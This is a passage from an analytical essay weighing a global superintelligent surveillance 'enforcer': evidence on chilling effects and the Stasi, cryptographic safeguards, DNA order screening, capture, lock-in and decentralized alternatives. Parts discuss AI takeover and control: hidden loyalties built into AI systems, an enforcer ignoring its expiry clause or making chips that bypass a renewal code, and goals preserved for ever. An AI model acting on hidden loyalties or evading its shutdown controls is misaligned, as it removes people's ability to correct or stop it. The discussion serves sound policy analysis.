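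Two other studies from the same period had similar results. Penney cites a study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker that found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. The Intercept (2016) reported a survey by the writers' organization PEN America in which one writer in six said they had curbed what they wrote. Writers who answer such a survey may be unusually worried about surveillance.

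Experiments are a cleaner test, and the effects they measure are mostly modest. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan and reminded a random subset that the government could see what they did online. The reminder raised self-censorship on sensitive political questions by 3.3 percentage points. The rise was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest, so the reminder mainly made better-informed people censor themselves. Promising another group that encryption would keep their answers confidential had no detectable effect.

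Festic, Büchi and colleagues contacted 827 internet users in Switzerland 19 times over six weeks for *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026) and showed them, at random, accounts of how organizations automatically collect people's data. After seeing an account, people felt less comfortable searching for information, giving opinions and disclosing personal details than they did at other times. But those who saw more accounts were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer. The experiment also measured comfort, not behavior, and people may do things that make them uncomfortable.

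Some studies found no chilling effect. Festic and colleagues list one by Mak and colleagues, which surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong and found that the national security law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. The law's opponents feared it more, took more care over their privacy, and became more politically active.

These experiments probably understate what total surveillance would do, because none of them made participants wear a camera around their necks. They measured only the effect of one more reminder on people who already lived with some surveillance.

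Researchers have hardly begun to measure the effects of AI that watches continuously. *Who Is in the Room* (2026), a study of AI recording in children's emergency care, raises, but does not measure, the possibility that doctors will avoid unconventional but appropriate decisions when they know a system is recording them. If they did, the AI would also learn from this changed behaviour instead of from normal practice. An enforcer would have the same problem, because it would learn what innocent behaviour looks like from people who were trying to look innocent.

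Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that AI removes an old limit on surveillance. Governments could already collect messages and locations in bulk, but they needed human analysts to make sense of them. Penney and Schneier expect dissent, creativity and innovation to become increasingly rare, a much stronger prediction than the experiments support.

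### What the Stasi left behind

East Germany is the best case for studying the long-term effects of mass surveillance. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or 0.84 per cent of the population. These informers kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours.

The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would mislead. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, instead used differences between Stasi districts. The East German state was highly centralized, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory, so neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could have very different numbers of informers. To separate the effect of district policy from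 local causes, Lichter and colleagues predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district. They then took a survey that had followed East Germans since 1990 and sorted the respondents by where they had lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

The average county had 380 active informers per 100,000 people. An extra 140 per 100,000 lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation. If trust follows a bell curve, this would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The same increase reduced monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. It also made people less interested in politics and less likely to work for themselves. These effects appeared up to two decades after the Stasi had gone.

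The effect on trust is small for any one person, but every county had informers, so the study only compares heavier surveillance with lighter surveillance and can't show how East Germans would have fared with none. The result counts against Bostrom's suggestion that better social control could create a climate of trust, at least when those in control use people's friends as informers.

### Would a machine do the same damage?

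Unlike the Stasi, a machine that reported only planned mass murder wouldn't need to recruit informers, so nobody would have to wonder which of their friends was one. The Stasi also punished suspects by keeping them out of university, blocking their promotions, spreading distorted stories about them and making trouble for their families. Lichter and colleagues find that differences in education explain much of the economic harm, so some of that harm may have come from the punishments, which the machine would not impose.

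Wikipedia's readers are a closer parallel. The American government said it was looking for terrorists, and reading an encyclopedia was legal, yet some people apparently stopped reading. An enforcer could similarly lead students to avoid subjects close to the acts it was looking for, such as microbiology and nuclear engineering. The world would then have fewer people able to develop vaccines, which would increase its need for an enforcer.

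How far people censor themselves depends on what they believe will happen. Arizona State University's *When speaking out feels risky* (2025) describes a mathematical model by Daymude and Axelrod of how surveillance, punishment and boldness interact. A much simpler calculation shows why a narrow mandate might not reassure people. Suppose that losing a job would be 200 times as bad for someone as voicing an unpopular opinion would be good. That person will keep quiet if they see more than a 0.5 per cent chance that their employer will one day hear the recording, even if the machine itself ignores their opinion.

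Even people who approve of surveillance may speak less freely under it. In an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, described by the magazine Reason, people who thought government surveillance was necessary were less willing to comment online even when they believed most people agreed with them.

Nielsen, however, finds it surprising that the NSA and the big technology companies have apparently hurt individuals so little. By his account, Apple holds much more information about him than the Stasi held about an ordinary East German. Most people who carry a phone don't behave as East Germans did. But this is limited evidence about a global enforcer, because Apple can't send a police drone and its customers can leave their phones at home.

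The best guess from this evidence is that a narrow and trusted machine would damage friendships much less than the Stasi did, but might still make people noticeably more cautious. However, nobody has studied a population that was watched everywhere.

### Does it matter if no human sees the footage?

If the machine deletes everything innocent before any person sees it, one could argue that it violates privacy much less, or not at all. People dislike a peeping Tom because another person sees them and forms an opinion. A smoke detector in a bedroom constantly tests the air, but nobody feels exposed to it. An airport scanner that shows the guard only knives intrudes less than a guard who unpacks every bag.

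The opposite answer is that privacy is control over who could know things about you. A landlord who keeps a key to your bedroom has power over you even if he never uses it, and you may live differently because of it. On this view, people lose control as soon as the machine starts recording, and deleting the footage afterwards limits the damage but doesn't restore that control. Stoycheff similarly describes online privacy as a right to control how one presents oneself.

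The first answer, that nobody is watching, is convincing for simple machines but less so for more intelligent ones. A smoke detector doesn't understand what it senses, but a superintelligence could work out from a few gestures that somebody was ill, in love or losing their faith, and act on it. If it also had a mind of its own, the answer would be false. The least intrusive machine would therefore be a narrow one that forgets at once, which is not the kind that the argument from foresight calls for.

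### Structured transparency

Bostrom leaves open how structured transparency, his safeguard of shared permission and restricted access, would work in detail. One version for the High-tech Panopticon might work like this:

1. The tag encrypts its recording before sending it, so the company that stores it cannot watch it.
2. A program checks the recording for a short, published list of activities. It reports either "nothing" or "possible match". Some kinds of encryption let a program do this without decrypting the data, though they are slow.
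3. If there is a possible match, the program sends a brief description to five independent parties, perhaps a court, a civil liberties group, an opposition party, a foreign inspectorate and the police. It doesn't tell them who the person is.
4. If enough of them agree, they combine their pieces of the key and open a few minutes of video, with the faces hidden. One officer watches it.
5. If the officer sees a real danger, a second vote releases the person's name and location to a response team.
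6. A permanent log records every request, so that auditors can look for abuse. The system destroys all other recordings after a fixed time.

Step 4 depends on a mathematical technique called secret sharing. In a simple version, the secret is the height at which a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party gets one point on the line. Any two parties can draw the line and find the secret, but one point alone is consistent with every possible answer. A more complicated curve can require three, four or five parties.

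The designers would have to choose how many of the five parties must agree. As before, suppose that each party has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing in time in a real emergency. Suppose also that each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, and that the parties are independent of one another.

| Parties that must agree | System fails to open in an emergency | Corrupt parties can open it by themselves |
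|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | About 1 in 2,200 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | About 1 in 120 |

Letting one party be absent makes the system ten times as dependable but about 46 times as easy to corrupt. It is optimistic to assume the parties are independent, since a government that controls the police may soon control the court. Voting would also be too slow to stop a plot that takes minutes.

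### Watching things instead of people

A less intrusive approach is to monitor the materials and equipment that a weapon requires. *Surveil things, not people*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), gave this idea its name. It starts from the worry that one person's share of the world's resources might become enough to destroy the world. Bostrom would apply the idea to biology by keeping machines that make DNA out of private hands and letting a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

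Cryptography could let a DNA synthesis company have its orders checked against a list of dangerous sequences without showing the harmless orders to any authority or revealing the list. Both protections matter because customers don't want the government to read their research, and the government doesn't want to hand out the list.

The company's computer first cuts the order into overlapping pieces. An order 1,000 letters long contains 951 pieces of 50 letters each. The computer turns each piece into a number, *x*, and disguises it by raising it to a secret power, *r*. It sends the result to the screening service, which raises that result to its own secret power, *k*, and sends it back. The company removes its disguise by taking the *r*th root, which leaves *x*^*k*. The service has already raised every number on the dangerous list to the power *k*, so the company can look for a match.

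If *x* = 2, *r* = 3 and *k* = 5, for example, the company sends 8, receives 32,768 and takes the cube root to get 32, which is 2^5. The company gets this result without showing the service the 2 or learning the 5. Numbers this small are easy to guess, so a real system would use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that is very difficult to reverse. Several independent bodies could each hold part of *k*, so that no single one could test sequences by itself.

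If there is no match, the company ships the order, and the only information the service gets is that someone ordered something. If there is a match, a human expert asks the customer for a permit. Chance matches would almost never occur, because a piece of 50 letters has about 10^30 possible sequences. False alarms would come mostly from harmless organisms that share genes with dangerous ones.

The company still has to read the order, since it makes the DNA. But the screening affects only people who order DNA, so no one else has to be watched at home. For a danger of this kind, there seems to be little reason to prefer the Panopticon. However, customers could go to a company that doesn't screen, or try to disguise what they were ordering. Screening can find only what somebody has put on the list, and it can't work at all when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries.

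### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could protect people from catastrophe while leaving them at least as free as they are today. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance". The system would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while preserving many kinds of privacy, freedom of action and the ability to develop most science and technology. By "provable" he means backed by very strong guarantees. Some could be mathematical proofs, like those behind good encryption, while others would have to be real-world safeguards, which can't be proved mathematically.

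He offers it as an alternative to efforts to build provably safe AI, which he thinks would help only if everyone who built a superintelligence had good intentions. Surveillance is preventive by nature and easier for one body to monopolize, so it might stop builders without good intentions.

Nielsen is hopeful because past surveillance systems were so badly designed from the public's point of view. Most had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives, and faced no effective competition. Designers could try to change all three. He contrasts these systems with the messaging app Signal, whose makers tried to put its users first.

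Two of Nielsen's points conflict, since a monopoly on surveillance has no competitors. One way to reconcile them would be to let rival organizations inspect a single network of sensors, and reward any that catches the operators breaking the rules. Nielsen has not worked out a design and says doing so would take extensive work. He is also extremely reluctant to accept anything like Bostrom's Panopticon, and suspects there are other solutions.

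### What no design yet guarantees

Cryptography can show that a program carried out a particular calculation, but not that nobody put a second camera in the room or that no copy of a deleted recording survives. The encryption may not last either, since weaknesses like those that Anthropic and OpenAI found could expose any recordings that somebody had already copied.

A design also cannot make people trust it. The promise of encryption in Kazakhstan may have failed because people saw no reason to believe it. In Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney warns that the fear of a digital profile that follows people for ever is changing "the baseline of how we live". People with that fear will act on it whether or not the system deletes its records.

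The hardest conflict is between protecting privacy and anticipating new weapons. A program that looks only for a short list of forbidden acts can ignore nearly everything people do, but an enforcer that has to notice weapons nobody has imagined cannot. Structured transparency could still control who sees what the enforcer reports, but the people giving permission would rely on the enforcer to tell them what it had found.

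## Could the enforcer's power be captured or become permanent?

Encryption and a short list of forbidden acts protect people only while whoever runs the system respects those safeguards. A general, a party or a company might seize the enforcer and use it against everyone else. Lawmakers might keep adding to the list until it covered strikes and protests as well as mass murder. Or the enforcer might keep following its founders' instructions long after people had decided the founders were wrong.

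Permanence makes the other dangers much worse. Suppose a decent government has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling to a tyrant, and a tyranny has a 5 per cent chance each year of ending. In the long run, people would live under tyranny about 2 per cent of the time. If an enforcer made tyrants impossible to remove, that share would climb towards 100 per cent, however small the yearly chance of a takeover. This is why lock-in, in which nobody can change a regime or its values any more, worries even people who think a takeover is unlikely.

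### Who could take control of it?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. Forethought summarizes three dangers they identified. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to institutions. Somebody could hide such a loyalty so well that nobody can detect it. And a few people could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

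Ordinary coups need the cooperation of many people, who may refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Whoever controlled the enforcer could use its drones instead of soldiers. An enforcer without human staff would also have nobody to leak its secrets the way Snowden leaked the NSA's.

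Forethought suggests training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and limiting even senior executives' access. These are sensible rules for an army, but using several suppliers is harder when there is only one global enforcer. And whoever trains the enforcer to refuse to help with coups could also train in an exception that engineers might not find.

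A small group could gain control of the enforcer without seizing it. Forethought points out that a project that builds superintelligence has to decide whose instructions the system follows. The obvious default is that the project's board has the last word whenever the written rules are unclear or need changing. If nobody chooses an alternative, a company's directors could end up controlling the global enforcer.

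The enforcer would have to resist capture every year. In the earlier example, where failure was five times as bad as devastation, building the enforcer reduced the expected loss only if its chance of going catastrophically wrong within a century was below 3.6 per cent. Even if accidents were impossible, the chance of capture would have to stay below about 1 in 2,700 per year.

### Does AI policing help rulers?

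The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of unrest with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. The data covered 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database of news reports, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in their area, officials bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras.

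The effect of the purchases on protest was harder to measure, because places that buy many cameras may differ from other places in how much unrest they have. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials cannot control. Weather that usually favours protest led to less of it where local governments had already bought more facial-recognition AI than where they had bought less.

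MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes the result as a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and government spending on it stimulates innovation. Firms that won these government contracts went on to produce more software for both the state and private customers.

The weather test is clever but not conclusive, because places that bought the AI may also have tightened control in other ways, and a database of news reports misses protests that censors keep out of the news. Still, Beraja and colleagues studied fairly simple software that left decisions to human police. An enforcer that could act by itself would presumably be much more useful to a ruler.

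### From mass murder to dissent

An enforcer's mandate could grow without a coup. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes three ways in which a superintelligence with limited authority could acquire more:

- Legislators see how well it works and hand it further tasks, each by a proper vote.
- It exceeds its powers in an emergency, succeeds, and gets approval afterwards.
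- Its field has no clear boundary. A machine responsible for preventing bioterrorism could find reasons to supervise farms, hospitals and universities.

Rost thinks each would need its own remedy: a constitution that is hard to amend, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body that decides where the boundaries lie.

A finance minister would also press for the system to be used against ordinary crime, because that would save money.

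The requirement that 99 per cent of people strongly oppose an act would give some protection, and Bostrom adds that the country's powerful groups should condemn it too. A protest movement with 5 per cent support would be safe, but a sect of a million people whom everybody else detests would not, because its members make up only one in 8,000 of the world's population. A ruler who controls the news can also make nearly everyone oppose an act. A safer rule would also require that the act could kill a very large number of people.

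Companies and governments are already fighting over who may set an AI's limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

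The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument would apply even more strongly to an enforcer, because anyone who gained control of a maker able to change it could take over the world's police. Making the enforcer impossible to change would remove that risk, but then nobody could correct a bad rule. The judges considered one country's dealings with one supplier, so they did not settle who should have such a power. Still, the dispute makes it hard to assume that a government would leave a company's limits on surveillance in place.

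### What usually ends a tyranny?

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's Reich lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax its rule after Mao died. In a 2005 preview of a book chapter for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this short duration was inherent in totalitarianism or a lucky accident.

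Caplan's answer depends on succession. A regime survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it, so it would like to keep them away from foreign ideas, but doing so risks leaving it dangerously behind freer rivals. Caplan concluded that the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem, and the greatest political danger is a move towards world government.

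A superintelligent enforcer would not grow old, so a ruling party could rely on it from one generation to the next, and the party would have no rival country to fall behind. People would have no example of a better system and nowhere to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people who suffered under a world government could not "vote with their feet".

In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork, and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the prospect. He also warns that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for creating such a government, which is close to what an opponent of the enforcer would argue.

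A reader of Caplan's earlier Econlib post argued that a world government would lack the foreign enemy that despots use to justify extraordinary powers. This is a fair point about world government in general, but an enforcer would always have an enemy because anybody might be plotting mass murder.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, gives a better reason for doubt. It notes that a lasting global tyranny requires several unlikely steps, since a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. But a working enforcer would already have power over every country, so a tyrant would only need to capture it.

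### How could a machine keep its goals for ever?

Human institutions change even when their founders don't want them to. Officials die, and their successors read the old texts differently. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could prevent this, and that an institution based on it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

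Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers could write a constitution, build an AI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it, and give that AI the power to do so. Finnveden and colleagues explain how that goal could then survive. The AI's owners can store exact copies of it in many places. If the working version changes as it learns, they can compare it with an original and reset it.

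Copying errors would not be much of an obstacle to permanence. Suppose the system keeps three copies, and each has an independent one in a million chance of an error at a given point between checks. If each check corrects that point to whatever at least two copies agree on, an error can persist only if at least two copies are wrong there. The chance of that is about 3 in a trillion, and more copies would reduce it further.

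All this assumes that engineers can give an AI the goals they intend. If they can't, the founders' values are less likely to last, but the same copying could preserve a mistake. The argument also shows only that lock-in is possible, since the founders could instead have the AI enforce a constitution that allows amendments.

### Would a global government kill more people than it saved?

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk. States have come closer than lone attackers to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's.

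Tabarrok thinks even a world government that sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophe would behave badly, because it could do its job only by staying in power. It would have to crush dissent, and he expects at least 15 per cent of people to resent it strongly. Killing that many would count as devastation by Bostrom's definition. The government would also suppress harmless inventions that might enrich a group that could challenge it, as merchants and industrialists once challenged Europe's landowners. And it would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, so it would look for black balls while forbidding everyone else to do so.

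He also doubts that a world government would use its power well. Most governments could tax carbon emissions, for example, but many subsidize fossil fuels instead, because the beneficiaries are organized and the public hardly notices the cost. A world government could spread such costs among more taxpayers.

A commenter on Tabarrok's essay objects that it treats Bostrom's ideas as a plan, even though Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government. The objection is justified, but Tabarrok's criticism still applies to authors who do want an enforcer.

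Tabarrok is more convincing about incentives than about numbers, because people who resent a government don't all rebel, and governments don't kill everyone who resents them. The history is also about human rulers, who wanted land, money or revenge. It is good evidence about what might happen if such rulers captured an enforcer, but much weaker evidence about a machine without those motives.

### Can people hold a superintelligence to account?

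Rost considers a fairly favourable case, in which the machine tries to do its job, its authority covers only one area, its mandate needs regular renewal, and people can suspend or replace it. Rost still finds serious problems, because theories of good government assume "cognitive comparability", the paper's term for rulers and ruled having roughly similar minds.

Accountability requires that people be able to see what an institution does, make it explain itself, and punish it for failing. A central bank that explains itself poorly can still be accountable, because legislators can look at the inflation rate and replace the bank's head. With a superintelligence, all three abilities depend on whether people can judge its work, so they are likely to fail together. Three independent checks that each miss one abuse in ten would together miss only one in a thousand, but if they all miss the same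 abuses, they would together miss one in ten.

Better tools might let engineers see how the machine reasons, but Rost argues that its reasoning might still be too complicated for any human to follow. People then could not tell whether they should accept its reasons. Even a benevolent enforcer could also dominate people. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, you are not free if somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, even if they never use it.

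Rost argues that the tests are not rigged to fail everything, since they give mixed results for central banks, courts that use risk-scoring software, and the European Union. The argument is a reply to the suspicion that a superintelligence was bound to fail tests designed for human governments.

This may apply less to a narrow enforcer, such as a machine allowed to stop people only for making a pathogen on a published list. Inspectors can test what is in the flask without understanding how the machine found it, just as people can see that a chess program has won without understanding its moves. Rost similarly suggests that such a machine may have to keep to areas where people can judge it by results.

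The inspectors would need their own samples and laboratories, since a machine that ran every camera and drone could fake the evidence. They would also learn about a missed plot only after the attack. Subject to these limits, the accountability objection does not rule out a narrow enforcer. Foresight was the main reason for wanting a superintelligence, but the objection is much stronger against an enforcer that acts on it, because no inspector could check a warning about a weapon that nobody else could imagine.

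A narrow mandate doesn't remove the problem of domination, because a machine with the means to detain anyone on Earth has that power regardless of what its mandate permits.

### Is it safer to build it in calm times?

Bostrom calls a surveillance system that a tyrant could switch on "turnkey totalitarianism". He responds to this risk by arguing that a careful project begun in calm times could pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic, and that the protection might be worth some extra risk of tyranny anyway.

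Suppose a system built calmly has a 5 per cent chance of leading to tyranny, and one built in a panic has a 40 per cent chance. Building it calmly would then lower the risk of tyranny if the chance of a panic was above 12.5 per cent. But a panic could also happen after the system was built. If a frightened government then had a 20 per cent chance of turning it against the public, the chance of a panic would have to be above about 24 per cent for building the system calmly to lower the risk.

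These numbers are invented, but Bostrom's reply depends on how likely a panic is, how well the safeguards would survive one, and whether people could later undo what they built during it. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards at the start of the Second World War and abolished them in 1952. If emergency measures are usually repealed like this, there is less reason to pre-empt them with something permanent. Bostrom's reply is strongest if the panic would produce an enforcer that nobody could switch off.

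### Who would enforce an expiry date?

Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought similarly recommends that major new institutions lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a certain amount of computation. Measuring the term in computation makes sense if AI causes a century of change in a few years.

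Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States. Temporary agreements might also make governments less afraid of joining an enforcer, provided they believed the agreements really were temporary.

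Ancient Rome shows why limits on an enforcer's power might not hold. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days, once he had dealt with the crisis. But Sulla and Julius Caesar, who both had loyal armies, later held the office without that limit. Rome still had a tradition of short dictatorships, but nobody was strong enough to impose it on them.

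The enforcer could enforce its own expiry date, as Goertzel's Nanny would have to after 200 years. A machine that faithfully followed its constitution would obey an expiry clause. But people want the clause mainly in case the machine's goals are wrong or somebody has tampered with them, and in those cases the machine might ignore it.

People could keep the means to shut the enforcer down by force, but they would need weapons able to defeat a machine designed to be stronger than any attacker. If the weapons worked, a plotter or an ambitious government could use them too.

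The most promising option is to design the enforcer to stop unless people act to keep it going. Its chips might need a new code every month, issued only if enough countries agreed. Countries could then stop the enforcer by refusing the code, without having to fight it. But this works only as long as neither the enforcer nor anyone who captures it can make chips that don't need the code. Goertzel's Nanny, which would control robot factories, could probably make its own. Plotters would also know the renewal date and could have weapons ready in case the countries failed to agree.

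Officials might never switch off the enforcer, even if the switch were reliable. If black balls still existed when the term ended, switching it off would be dangerous, and every official who voted to do so would risk being blamed for the next attack. A ten-year mandate that officials renew nine times out of ten lasts a century on average. They would have a real choice at the expiry date only if somebody had spent the term developing other defences.

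The countries that hold the codes would also have to remain independent of one another. Suppose there are five, and each has a 1 per cent chance every year of falling permanently under the same would-be ruler's control. After 50 years, that ruler would have about a 31 per cent chance of controlling at least three of them and about a 1 per cent chance of controlling all five. Requiring all five to renew the code is therefore much safer against capture than requiring three, but it would also let any one of them switch off the world's protection, or threaten to do so to extract concessions from the others.

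## Can a vulnerable world be made safe without a single enforcer?

The countries holding the codes would face this dilemma only because all the world's protection came from one machine. If many smaller measures protected the world instead, people could repeal or lose one and still have the rest. The case for an enforcer depends on the claim that such measures could never be enough.

### Getting the defence first

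Even someone who thinks people will eventually invent everything possible can accept Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, because it matters whether protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. Nielsen's example is an effective missile shield, which could arrive before or after many countries have intercontinental missiles.

In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when the weapon appears and closes when affordable protection does. If a weapon will arrive in ten years and a defence in thirty, and each year between carries a 2 per cent risk of devastation, the total risk is about 33 per cent. If researchers delay the weapon by five years and bring the defence forward by ten, the gap shrinks from 20 years to five, and the risk falls to about 10 per cent. But if no defence is possible, the vulnerability never closes, and the delay only postpones it by five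 years.

Bostrom finds some consequences of the principle obvious. Nobody should work on biological weapons, or on ways for one person to drastically alter the climate. Scientists should think carefully before improving DNA synthesis machines, and put more effort into spotting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. Other cases are harder to judge. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs".

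Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has turned the principle into a programme called d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) adds the condition that defences must not give more power to a central authority. He cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of what people may propose when they pursue defence without that condition. He objects that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He writes that research funded by several governments may have started the covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The first example is disputed, but the second illustrates well how one authority's mistake can mislead everyone who relies on it.

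Buterin imagines a new virus threatening a city in 2042. Air filters are widespread, people carry pocket testers that can detect the virus in a breath, and instructions for making a vaccine are only weeks away. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester finds the virus and stay at home when they are infected, and the outbreak is over within two months.

An outbreak could shrink even if only some people take precautions. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and filters halve that to two. If the 60 per cent who take precautions pass on 90 per cent fewer infections, the number falls to 2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or 0.92. Because this is below one, each round of infections is smaller than the last.

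Filters and masks can end an outbreak even if four people in ten ignore the advice, whereas the police in the earlier example had to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts. They also work equally well no matter who released the virus. But they would not be enough to stop a virus as contagious as measles. If each infected person would normally infect 15 others, the same precautions would only reduce that number to about 3.5. A virus that spread for months before causing symptoms could also infect much of the world before anyone knew what to test for, and filters would not stop a nuclear explosion.

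### Who pays for it?

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) argues that people have to choose the direction of technology deliberately, because the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead to the right one. Nielsen asks when society supplies too little safety, and thinks markets will fail to supply, or even oppose, some kinds of safety.

Suppose an air filter costs $50 and prevents $100 of expected harm, but only $20 of that benefit goes to the buyer. Everybody would be better off if everybody had one, yet nobody has a financial reason to buy one. Governments usually solve such problems with taxes. But when a danger is worldwide, each government is in the same position as a person deciding whether to buy a filter, because most of the benefit of its spending goes to other countries.

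Buterin wants defences that nobody controls, which makes them harder to fund, because companies often make money by controlling something. He has helped to develop "quadratic funding", in which a common fund tops up private donations according to how many people give. In the simplest version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives only that $100.

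This rewards projects that many people value without letting an official choose between them. Buterin admits that it can become a popularity contest, in which visible projects win money and the unglamorous ones that others depend on get none. In his later scheme, "deep funding", jurors compare two projects at a time, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of other projects. He mentions a study in which people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. If people value protection against catastrophes the same way, they will pay far too little for it. Both schemes also need somebody to put money in the common fund.

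Liability law could make companies pay for the damage they cause. Buterin suggests also holding owners liable for any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. But no company could pay for a billion deaths, and Buterin concedes that liability does little about militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence.

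### Controlling the ingredients

A government doesn't have to watch everybody if every attacker needs something scarce. For biological weapons, the best candidate is made-to-order DNA. Bostrom suggests screening DNA orders, checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, licensing amateur biologists and limiting access to the newest instruments. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats order screening and laboratory regulation as parts of prevention, along with controls on AI models and biological data.

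No treaty requires DNA companies to screen their orders, but members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that includes several large suppliers, have done so voluntarily since 2009. Voluntary screening protects less than its market share suggests. If nine suppliers in ten screen, an attacker who knows this can go to the tenth. And background checks might not have stopped the anthrax letters if a trusted researcher sent them.

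The scarce ingredient for AI is computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Neither rule sets a worldwide limit on model size.

Buterin would consider something stronger if liability were not enough. Large AI chips could contain a component that shuts them down unless three international bodies each sign a permission every week. The signatures would work for all chips or for none, so no government could exempt its own army. He wants the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. This resembles the renewable code for an enforcer, but if the bodies refused to sign, the world would temporarily lose most of its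 AI rather than its police.

He calls this a stopgap because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do what today's supercomputers can in about five years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical. They see no bottleneck for AI as hard to get around as enriched uranium is for nuclear weapons, since AI's main techniques are well known and freely available models are only months behind the best. They are right about models that already exist, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Chip controls are more promising for preventing the next, larger model.

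### Teaching a model less

Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous before releasing it by removing material about weapons or cyberattacks from its training data. This should work best when the dangerous knowledge is a narrow set of facts that the model can't work out from the rest of the data. It should work less well for hacking, which requires much the same knowledge as programming.

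If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can also undo the removal by training the model further on whatever the developer left out.

### A map of possible inventions

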